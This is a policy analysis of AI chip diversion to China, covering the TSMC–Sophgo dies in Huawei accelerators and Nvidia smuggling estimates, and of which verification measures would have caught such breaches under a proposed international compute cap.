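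*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that BIS also sharply narrowed a fast route through approved packaging companies, to stop Chinese firms from obtaining chips through shell companies in other countries. South Korea's chip industry feared that Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers would lose business.

Much of the rule deals with computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Until November they could legally rent Nvidia's best chips by the hour in countries such as Malaysia. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a score of roughly 15,800, so the threshold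 equals about 760 H100s.

Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to BIS (2026), which administers the controls. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". Companies again have to comply before commenting, with a deadline of 19 January 2027.

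### What the presumption gains and costs

The new presumption makes an order like Sophgo's much harder to place. A Chinese designer can no longer get an advanced chip made by understating its performance, because a description of the chip is not enough to overcome the presumption. The change also affects AI chips that may have been lawful. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November, though Reuters could not verify the arrangements.

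This extra strictness mainly helps catch chips whose purpose is hard to recognise, such as dies that stay below the limits individually but that someone later combines in one package. It was not needed to catch the Sophgo die. By Heim's account, that design was plainly for AI, so an honest technical check should have identified it.

The burden falls on lawful customers. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) notes that 16 and 14 nm chips, whose process generation is about a decade old, go into phones, televisions and cars. Samsung also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters cites.

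An invented example shows what the trade-off depends on. Suppose Chinese designers place 1,000 advanced orders in a year, of which 10 are secretly for a forbidden buyer. Technical checks catch eight of the 10 and clear all 990 lawful orders. A presumption that stopped every order would catch the other two, but it would also hold up the 990 lawful ones, or

990 / 2 = 495 lawful orders for each extra diversion stopped.

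If only one order in 1,000 were a diversion and the checks missed a fifth of diversions, the ratio would be about 5,000 to one. Nobody outside the foundries and governments knows how common diversion is, so the public cannot tell which ratio is more accurate. The size of the orders also matters. Sophgo's produced between two and three million dies, and preventing one diversion on that scale could justify delaying many small orders for television chips.

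Licensing can reduce the burden, but only if BIS processes applications quickly and approves harmless chips. Otherwise the presumption effectively bans the affected designers from advanced manufacturing. Some of them would probably turn to SMIC, and TSMC would no longer hold records of their designs and order volumes.

The presumption also depends on the foundry knowing that a designer is Chinese. A company could hide its Chinese owner and present itself as, for example, a Japanese start-up. TSMC's new guidance therefore calls for closer scrutiny of parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan. These checks more directly address the problem in the Sophgo case, where TSMC apparently did not know who would receive the dies.

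### China's response

China condemned the November rule the day after its release. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule went against agreements between the two countries' leaders and endangered the global chip supply. It said China would "take countermeasures" if the United States persisted, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). The ministry also asked for talks. Xi Jinping was about to host Donald Trump at a summit in Shenzhen, and the countries' trade truce was due to expire in January.

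The objection about supply has some merit, since TSMC and Samsung did halt shipments, and chips for cars and televisions are not obvious threats to national security. BIS covers them because a foundry can be deceived about what a chip is for. The Sophgo case makes that concern reasonable, but it does not show that stopping whole classes of orders is proportionate. China also rejects Washington's claim to decide what a Taiwanese factory may sell to a Chinese company.

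China acted against a source of evidence in October 2025, when it put TechInsights on its unreliable entity list. Bloomberg publicised the firm's discovery of TSMC dies in the Ascend 910C that same month. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one. Such a listing can bar a foreign company from trade and investment in China, and it may make Chinese firms unwilling to deal with TechInsights. TechInsights still examined Huawei's next phone processor two months later, but the listing may hinder its work on accelerators more, because they are harder to obtain than phones.

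## How large a breach of a compute cap do these cases suggest, and how late would it be found?

If the TSMC diversion had happened under a compute cap, the undeclared chips could have totaled roughly a million H100-equivalents. At the pace of detection in 2023 and 2024, finding them might have taken between nine months and almost two years. These figures are not a forecast, because no such cap exists and inspectors under a working one would have evidence that outsiders lacked in those years.

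### What a cap would count

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out one of the more detailed proposals for a compute cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fear that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring. To enforce this, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how owners use them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, together outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does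 not yet exist.

Other proposals would set much looser limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. Two of those four would ban computing clusters above 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations a second and require licences from 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the bans would start at about 5,000 or 50,000 H100s and the licences at about 50 or 500.

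Export controls restrict who may supply chips to whom. A cap would instead limit how much computing power a country may hold, or hold unmonitored, regardless of who made the chips. Today a dealer in China can sell smuggled Nvidia chips without breaking Chinese law, but under a cap the Chinese government would have agreed to find and declare them.

The five explanations for a surprising chip would therefore raise different questions:

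| Explanation | Question under a cap |
|---|---|
| Lawful domestic manufacture | Did China declare the factory and its output? |
| Domestic manufacture with unlawfully obtained tools or software | The same, though missing tools could point to an undeclared factory |
| Pre-ban stockpile | Did the opening count include it? |
| Third-party diversion | Did the dies end up in a declared total, whoever ordered them? |
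| Smuggled finished chips or memory | Did the chips reach a monitored site? |

The Mate 60 Pro would not have breached a cap on AI accelerators, because a phone processor isn't an accelerator. Inspectors would still have learned from it that SMIC had a production line capable of making accelerator dies, and they could have checked whether China had declared that line.

A compute cap would change the treatment of stockpiles most, because it would no longer matter when the chips were bought. A lawfully bought stockpile that China left out of the opening count would be as much a breach as a smuggled one.

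The opening count would also have to include parts. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends for 2024. If nearly all of them were 910Bs, every die came from TSMC, and a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, Huawei used about 630,000 dies that year. That would have left between two thirds and four fifths of the TSMC dies in storage. Inspectors who counted only finished accelerators at the end of 2024 would have missed most of the diverted computing power.

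### The TSMC dies in H100-equivalents

The Ascend 910C has a rating of about 0.8 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI usually compares chips by their 8-bit speed, but the 910C does not natively support the 8-bit format it uses, so it compares 16-bit speeds instead. Each 910C needs two dies, which gives:

| | 2 million dies | 2.9 million dies |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910Cs, before packaging losses | 1.00 million | 1.45 million |
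| H100-equivalents, before losses | 0.80 million | 1.16 million |
| H100-equivalents, if 75% survive packaging | 0.60 million | 0.87 million |
| The same, at 60% of an H100 per chip | 0.45 million | 0.65 million |

Huawei put some of the dies into 910Bs, but this barely changes the total because a 910B has one die and roughly half the computing power of a two-die 910C. The last row uses DeepSeek's reported finding, cited by CSIS, that a 910C delivers about 60 per cent of an H100's performance when running a finished AI model. DeepSeek reportedly found the chip unattractive for training, so the dies were probably even less useful for that purpose, which most of the proposed limits target.

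Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a country actively hid a data centre, nobody could rule out a single site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be hard to hide. They note that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, while a site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

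The TSMC dies represented 8 to 116 times as much compute as such a site before packaging losses, and 6 to 87 times as much after them. But the hidden-site estimate is for one building, while the dies supplied a whole country. Sixty sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each could have absorbed 600,000, and each would have been near the limit of what satellites can detect, so a diversion can be very large without creating any site that is easy to see.

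Huawei also sold its accelerators to Chinese cloud companies and had no need to hide them. A government hiding such accelerators would have to power, cool and staff the sites without detection or leaks. Ascends are less efficient than Nvidia's chips, so a hidden Ascend site would need more electricity than an Nvidia site with the same rated compute. The diversion is good evidence that a country can acquire a million undeclared H100-equivalents, but much weaker evidence that it could use them in secret.

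### Three delays

The TSMC case had three separate delays:

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First supply to discovery | 2023 or early 2024 to October 2024 | About 9 to 21 months |
| Discovery to cut-off | October 2024, with a general rule in January 2025 | Days or weeks for Sophgo; 3 months for the rule |
| Cut-off to exhaustion of the stock | October 2024 to some time in 2026 | About 15 to 26 months |

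The first delay is the least certain, because the sources disagree about whether the supply began in 2023 or 2024. Sophgo must have placed its first order before TSMC delivered any dies, so the delay from first order to discovery was longer whichever year is correct. Discovery also depended on chance, because it came when a commercial laboratory happened to obtain the right card.

TSMC's quick cut-off prevented further deliveries but did nothing about the two to three million dies it had already made.

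In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up the TSMC dies within nine months, by about June 2026. Epoch AI models the foreign stockpile as fully spent in 2026, but its calculation tracks memory more closely than dies, so some dies may last longer. Under export controls, this third delay let Huawei keep building accelerators, because the United States had no way to reach dies in China. Under a cap, inspectors could have used the same period to demand that China declare or destroy the dies.

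The breach would continue even after the dies ran out. The finished accelerators can work for years, and under a cap they would remain undeclared until their owners reported them or inspectors found them.

The second delay was much longer for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, between 5 and 17 months after the inquiry began. In November 2026 the criminal investigation was still open, and the statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

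The difference is probably that TSMC had stronger evidence. It could match a die to an order, whereas Commerce had a customer that looked suspicious. An inspector enforcing a cap would often start with weaker evidence, as Commerce did.

### Smuggled Nvidia chips

Smuggling of finished Nvidia chips may have brought China about as much computing power as the TSMC dies. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total and well above the 400,000 that Epoch AI says Chinese customers had bought from Nvidia through official channels since 2022.

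Publicly alleged cases total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up most of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. In the other case, Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000. The roughly 50,000 missing processors equal about 111,000 H100s, but nobody has shown publicly that they went to China.

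Epoch AI estimates total smuggling from the alleged cases by guessing what share of smuggling comes to light. Its median guess, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, is 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. The total depends heavily on this guess. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, a detection rate of 25 per cent would imply a total of 520,000, while 10 per cent would imply 1.3 million and 80 per cent about 160,000.

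Epoch AI therefore makes a second estimate from the Chinese market, by multiplying the number of dealers by the chips each one sells. This gives a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the alleged cases, and the published figure blends the two. Two other groups have made estimates, Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Aqib Zakaria at ChinaTalk. In thousands of H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent intervals, they compare as follows:

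| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103 (13–599) | Based on CNAS | 159 (64–419) |
| 2025 | None | 312 (176–565) | 480 (189–1,289) |
| Cumulative | None | 452 (194–1,300) | 663 (294–1,593) |

The agreement between the three estimates is only mildly reassuring. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took the structure of its market estimate and several inputs from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

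Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price in the Supermicro case. Two countries' records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods in transit, and some of the servers may have contained no restricted chips, but a gap this large makes the lowest smuggling estimates harder to believe. The 180,000 should not be added to the total, because many of the same chips may already be in it.

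Some smuggling may also bypass the dealers whom journalists can find. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified three likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips. In one, Chinese universities and research institutes acquire the chips directly. Epoch AI assumes about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through intermediaries. If the true share is lower, its market estimate is too low.

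### Chips without a listed owner

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Using Epoch AI's data, they write that 15.7 million have a known owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to other owners. They think further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

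The 20.2 million figure is almost certainly in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total.

Most of the 3.36 million are also unlisted rather than missing. Epoch AI says their owners are probably mainly smaller cloud companies, along with firms and laboratories that buy their own chips. Tesla, for example, has publicly reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. The smuggled chips are probably in this group too, because Epoch AI leaves them out of its main total for China and assumes that Nvidia's largest customers did not resell them. At the median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of the group.

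A million is therefore a rough guess at what is actually missing. The true number could be higher, because the total leaves out Nvidia's unsold inventory and would not have included TSMC dies that Huawei had yet to build into accelerators.

Epoch AI's figures for well-known owners are uncertain on a similar scale. Its interval for Google's own chips runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a range of 1.4 million, which is wider than the whole TSMC diversion. Under a cap, Google would have to report its holdings, so this kind of uncertainty should shrink quickly, but uncertainty about owners who don't want to report would remain. Governments may already know more than the public. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate, but argues that the government cannot know how China uses its computing power without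 better information about customers.

### Where a cap would leak most

The initial count would probably be the largest source of uncounted compute, because it would have to cover every existing chip and die, including those that owners had spent years hiding to evade export controls. China's government may not know where all the smuggled chips are, so it could sign an honest declaration that missed hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents. Other countries could mistake the gap for deliberate cheating.

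China would have the same worry about the United States. According to Epoch AI, five American companies own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. If they left 1 per cent of that unreported, 140,000 H100-equivalents would be missing from the count, more than the largest hidden site that Koopmanschap and Barten consider would hold.

Once the count was complete, undeclared production in China would probably become a bigger risk than another diversion from TSMC. Unlike an order at TSMC, an accelerator made by SMIC with Chinese memory might leave no records with a company outside China. Hiding a tenth of the output that Epoch AI forecasts for Huawei in 2026 would leave about 88,000 H100-equivalents undeclared. Smuggling might decline if China could lawfully buy chips up to its limit, but anyone planning to exceed the limit would still have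 a reason to smuggle.

Errors of this size matter more when the limit is low. The interval for the estimated number of smuggled chips is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide. That would make a national limit of one million impossible to verify on present evidence, but it would be less than 7 per cent of a limit of 20 million.

A national total is not enough to check a limit on individual sites, because it does not show where the chips are. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, owners could lawfully spread 660,000 H100-equivalents over about 41,000 unmonitored groups of 16. A single hidden site with 10,000 would have 625 times that limit. Of the two proposed bans on fast clusters, it would be at twice the stricter threshold and a fifth of the looser one.

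Such a site would not need long to do something forbidden. At half its rated 8-bit speed it would perform about 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the 10²⁴ FLOP training limit in

10²⁴ / 10¹⁹ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

If inspectors took nine months to find the site, it could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, roughly 60 times what Scher and colleagues estimate DeepSeek used to train its R1 model.

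## Which monitoring measures would have caught the diversion and cleared the domestic chip?

Tracking each die from TSMC to an installed accelerator would probably have exposed the diversion within months, without raising a false alarm over the Mate 60 Pro. Counting a factory's output would not have been enough, because the dies came from a known factory, for a named customer, and TSMC's output would have matched its records. The account of who would use the dies was apparently false, and detecting that required checking where they went after they left TSMC.

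To test the main proposals, suppose a compute cap was already in force in 2022 and inspectors had access to factories in China and Taiwan. The violation to catch would have been the delivery of two to three million AI dies to an undeclared user. An accusation over the Mate 60 Pro would have been a false alarm, because the cap would have allowed phone processors.

Each month of earlier detection would have denied Huawei roughly 40,000 to 130,000 H100-equivalents, before packaging losses. This assumes that TSMC delivered the dies at a steady rate, which works out to between 95,000 and 320,000 a month, depending on the total and the starting date.

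### Checks at the factory

Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include **inspection of chip factories**. One of them, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), suggests that inspectors examine a sample of chips, possibly midway through production, or stay at the factory permanently. At TSMC, inspectors could have recognised Sophgo's die as an AI chip from its size and layout. But TSMC makes AI chips for many customers, and its wafer counts would have matched Sophgo's orders. Inspectors would have known that the dies existed and who had ordered them, but not that they were going to Huawei.

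Inspectors at SMIC would have seen the N+2 process well before the phone went on sale. Scher and colleagues think AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips, partly by their large high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and matrix-multiplication circuits, so the Mate 60 Pro's processor should have passed. Inspectors would have had to keep returning, though, because the same line could later make accelerator dies.

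**Customer checks by foundries** offered the earliest chance to stop the order, before TSMC made any wafers. Sophgo was not on the US list of restricted companies, as Clarke notes in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*, so a search for its name would have found nothing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends searching company filings for hidden owners, but Sophgo's known ties were to Bitmain, not Huawei.

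Comparing the order with Sophgo's usual business would have raised more questions, but Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this kind of check as low. A believable cover story could have defeated it.

TSMC wrote in its 2024 annual report that its role "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products. This is true of a foundry with many customers, but TSMC also has an interest in saying so while it faces a possible penalty. For an order of millions of AI dies, it could have asked which company would package them and which data centres would buy the accelerators. The same questions at SMIC would not have raised suspicion about the Mate 60 Pro, because a phone company was ordering a phone processor.

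**Matching ordered designs against known chips** works well once someone has the chip to match. TSMC could compare Sophgo's order with the Ascend 910B after TechInsights had taken one apart. Before that, the closest design TSMC had was the original Ascend 910, which was quite different. A search for similar blocks might have found a resemblance, but it could also have flagged legitimate designs that contain the same licensed circuits.

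An agreement could require companies to file the layouts of their AI chips in advance. If Huawei had filed the 910B's layout, TSMC could have matched the order to it immediately. A company planning to cheat would not file its design, so matching mainly prevents repeat orders for chips that inspectors already know. The Mate 60 Pro's processor was a new phone design, so it would not have matched any AI chip.

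### Following the dies

**Tracking from wafer to installation.** Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer following chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because lost chips are hard to find. Every company that handles a chip would document its transfer and storage. For each customer, inspectors could then check that

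dies delivered = dies installed + dies in storage + dies scrapped.

Sophgo would have had to show inspectors its accelerators or its stored dies. Epoch AI assumes that memory takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator. If dies take as long, the absence of Sophgo accelerators should have become suspicious within about half a year. Counting its stored dies could have exposed the diversion sooner.

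Scrap is the weak point, because a company could report working dies as broken. If it received 2.9 million dies and lost 20 per cent of them in packaging but reported losing 25 per cent, it could hide 145,000 working dies, or about 58,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues would count broken chips as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, and the same rule would have to cover bare dies.

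A factory that under-reports its yield can hide a larger share of its output when the true yield is low. At a true yield of 25 per cent, a wafer with room for 80 dies gives 20 working ones. A factory that reported 20 per cent could hide four of them, a fifth of its real output. At a true yield of 80 per cent, under-reporting by the same five points would hide only 6 per cent. SMIC's reported yield on the 910B was about 20 per cent, so inspectors there would need to test or destroy the rejected dies.

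Inspectors would also have to check that installed chips are real. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers in place of machines they had already sent to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works.

US investigators pieced together recent smuggling cases from shipping and payment records, but only months or years later, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over mobile networks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that inspectors cross-check a registry against factory logs, customs papers and the purchases of large cloud companies. Routine checks of this kind could have shown that nobody was buying accelerators from Sophgo.

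Inspectors checking memory and packaging accounts would have seen that Sophgo had many dies and apparently no memory, while Huawei's suppliers had a lot of memory and no declared dies to use it with. Both the 910B and the 910C use four HBM stacks per processor die, so 2.9 million dies would need 11.6 million stacks before packaging losses, which is close to the 13 million foreign stacks that Patel and colleagues think China obtained.

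However, Samsung reportedly shipped seven million of those memory stacks in December 2024, after TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo. At most six million could have arrived earlier, enough for 1.5 million dies. Tracking memory shipments could therefore have revealed a large hidden programme during 2024, but not its full size.

A simple count would also have missed some memory. Patel and colleagues describe a scheme in which suppliers sent HBM to China attached to chips that did not work. A packaging account would have to cover these products as well as loose stacks. It would not have flagged the Mate 60 Pro, because phones don't use HBM.

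Seven of the eight proposals include a **chip location registry**. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) discusses rules that would allow data-centre chips only in production, storage, data centres, disposal sites or brief transit between them. To catch the diversion, the registry would have had to include bare dies as well as finished accelerators. Sophgo would then have had to report where its dies were.

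The usual ways of checking a chip's location would have helped little. One method times a chip's replies to servers in known places, but a bare die can't reply. Huawei designed the finished accelerators, so it would have had to build in the feature that revealed their location.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners at random to send a particular chip to a US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. This is a good test of whether a chip has left the country. But Sophgo and Huawei are both in China, so Huawei could have lent Sophgo the requested die before the deadline. To catch the diversion, inspectors would have needed to request many dies at once or visit Sophgo's warehouse.

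### Checks from outside

A teardown of a single 910B could have revealed the TSMC die as soon as Huawei began selling accelerators that contained it, in 2023 or early 2024. Under an agreement, inspectors could choose random samples from owners' stocks instead of buying whatever reached the market. They would still have needed TSMC's records to identify who bought the dies and how many.

A teardown is also the best way to rule out diversion in the Mate 60 Pro, since one showed within days that SMIC had made the processor. It could not show whether China had declared the production line.

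Packaging millions of dies must have involved many people. Scher and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers among employees, contractors and suppliers, cancelling any secrecy agreements that would prevent them from reporting violations, and offering them asylum. A tip could have exposed the diversion at any time, but one might never have come.

Insiders often know only their own part of the work. Potkin and Zhu's sources, for example, may well have been right about SMIC's part in making Ascends, but they revealed nothing about TSMC's. Whistleblowing is also the measure most likely to have caused a false alarm over the Mate 60 Pro, because rumours that SMIC had deceived its equipment suppliers were already circulating. A tip is therefore better used to prompt an inspection than to justify a penalty.

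| Measure | What it could have shown about the TSMC dies | Earliest likely time | Main gap | False alarm over the Mate 60 Pro? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory inspection | TSMC was making a large AI die for Sophgo | First production run | Who used the dies | Unlikely |
| Tracking to installation | Sophgo had too few accelerators or stored dies | Within about six months of delivery | Working dies reported as scrap | Unlikely |
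| Customer checks | The order did not fit Sophgo's business | Before production | A believable cover story | Unlikely |
| Design matching | The order matched the 910B | October 2024, or at the order if Huawei had filed the design | Designs nobody has filed or examined | Unlikely |
| Memory and packaging accounts | Huawei had memory for undeclared accelerators | During 2024 | Memory hidden in other products | No |
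| Random teardowns | TSMC had made the die | Soon after the first sales | The buyer and the quantity | Not about its origin |
| Location registry | Sophgo could not produce its dies | First stock check | Dies lent back for the check | Unlikely |
| Whistleblowers | Part or all of the scheme | Unpredictable | Insiders with partial knowledge | Possible |

Tracking to installation and a memory account look like the strongest pair of measures. Their records would come from different companies in different countries, so a cheat would have to falsify both sets and make them match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends largely independent layers of verification for a similar reason.

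### Is the supply chain concentrated enough?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments can track new AI chips because so few companies make them. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic dies and dominates the packaging used for leading accelerators. Three companies make HBM, and only ASML makes EUV machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a few sites. Scher and Thiergart also note that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips.

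The Sophgo case supports part of this argument. TSMC stopped the supply quickly once it learned of the diversion, but the diversion had gone unnoticed for months at the most concentrated point in the industry. Concentration leaves fewer places to watch and makes shipments easier to stop, but it does not show where a die will end up.

The companies on Koopmanschap and Barten's list also matter much less to China's own production. An Ascend 950PR with SMIC dies and Chinese memory would need neither TSMC nor any of the three HBM makers, and SMIC works without EUV machines. SMIC is expanding quickly, and Huawei is building its own factories. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei bought $7.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, after buying almost none in 2022, and that its network of chip-related shell companies is growing. Two Chinese packaging firms are developing the steps that turn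 CXMT's memory wafers into HBM.

Barnett (2026) expects in *The Closing Window* that tracking will become substantially harder if production spreads out like this. China's share of world output is still small, but that would not reassure an American government worried mainly about China.

The best reply is that chip factories are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can build a covert factory for leading AI chips today. Even if smaller factories became good enough, they would be easier to find than the data centres they supplied. SemiAnalysis has tracked Huawei's new factories and equipment purchases without special access, which suggests that inspectors could find them too. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any AI chip factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production.

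Inspectors could also track chipmaking machines, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes. Tracking would probably have revealed the American equipment that SMIC reportedly obtained from SiEn and Pensun.

This reply works against a secret factory but not against theft from a declared one. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 20,000 Ascend 950s. If a quarter were lost in packaging and a wafer gave 54 working dies, SMIC would need

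20,000 × 2 / 0.75 / 54 ≈ 990 wafers.

That is about half a day's production at the 60,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues expected for 2026, and less than two days' even at a yield of 10 per cent. Inspectors would therefore have to follow individual wafers and dies inside SMIC as well as know where the factory is. Halting production is also possible, but it would be a very expensive response to a small discrepancy if the same line also made phone chips.

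*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that evaders could combine registered chips with older, unregistered ones to exceed a limit unnoticed. Even perfect tracking of new dies would not reveal Huawei's existing stock.

### How an honest party could clear itself

China could have prevented most of the confusion over the Mate 60 Pro by declaring the N+2 process in advance, along with the production line's capacity and intended products. Inspectors would then have had to check that declaration instead of working out how an unexpected chip was made.

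The draft by Scher and colleagues makes it difficult to clear the domestic chip, because it restricts research into better ways of making AI-relevant chips. Its technical body would decide which research to monitor and which to ban. If it banned work on a process like N+3, SMIC would have a reason to hide the process even if it were only for phone chips. SMIC would have much less reason to hide it under a cap that limited only the number of AI chips.

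SMIC could also provide a sample die from each declared process, which analysts of a new process normally lack. A laboratory could then compare the chip in a store-bought phone directly with the sample.

Both sides would have to trust the laboratory. China has blacklisted TechInsights, and SemiAnalysis is an American company that argues for tighter controls on China. A Chinese and an American laboratory could examine matching samples, with a third to settle disagreements. The draft applies a similar principle to inspections of suspected sites, where the accused country and its accuser must both approve the inspectors.

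Trade secrets are a harder problem. Inspectors would need SMIC's yield to check its scrap, and details of its machines to check its capacity. The United States could use the same facts to choose its next export controls. The draft requires inspectors to protect sensitive information, but it requires the technical body to give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives, unfiltered. China would probably want most of the factory data to stay with the inspectors, who could report only whether the accounts balanced. TSMC's customers, including Nvidia, would have similar concerns about Chinese officials reading their orders.

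An accused country would also need time to explain. The draft gives it 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Five days could have been enough for the Mate 60 Pro if SMIC had already declared N+2. Five days would probably have been too short for a teardown of Huawei's Qingyun laptop, whose chip TechInsights identified only the month after its launch. A declaration of old stock when the cap began would have shown at once whether the laptop's chip came from that stock.

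A sensible procedure would require records within days but allow several weeks for laboratory work. Shipments of the disputed chips could stop in the meantime. The time for testing matters because the draft allows countries to sabotage or attack AI facilities as a last resort, so acting on a false alarm could do far more harm than fining an innocent company.

Many of these measures depend on consent that the export controls never had. Without China's help, outsiders could still check TSMC's customers, Samsung's memory sales and any Huawei products they managed to buy, but they could not count rejected dies at SMIC, visit Sophgo's warehouse or protect a whistleblower who stayed in China. Inspectors at TSMC would need permission from Taiwan's government, which Beijing does not recognise.

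A government could also withhold consent after signing an agreement. In the draft, an inspection of a suspected site needs approval from every member of a council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Barnett adds that governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. A refusal would be grounds for suspicion, but an honest government with military secrets to protect might also refuse.
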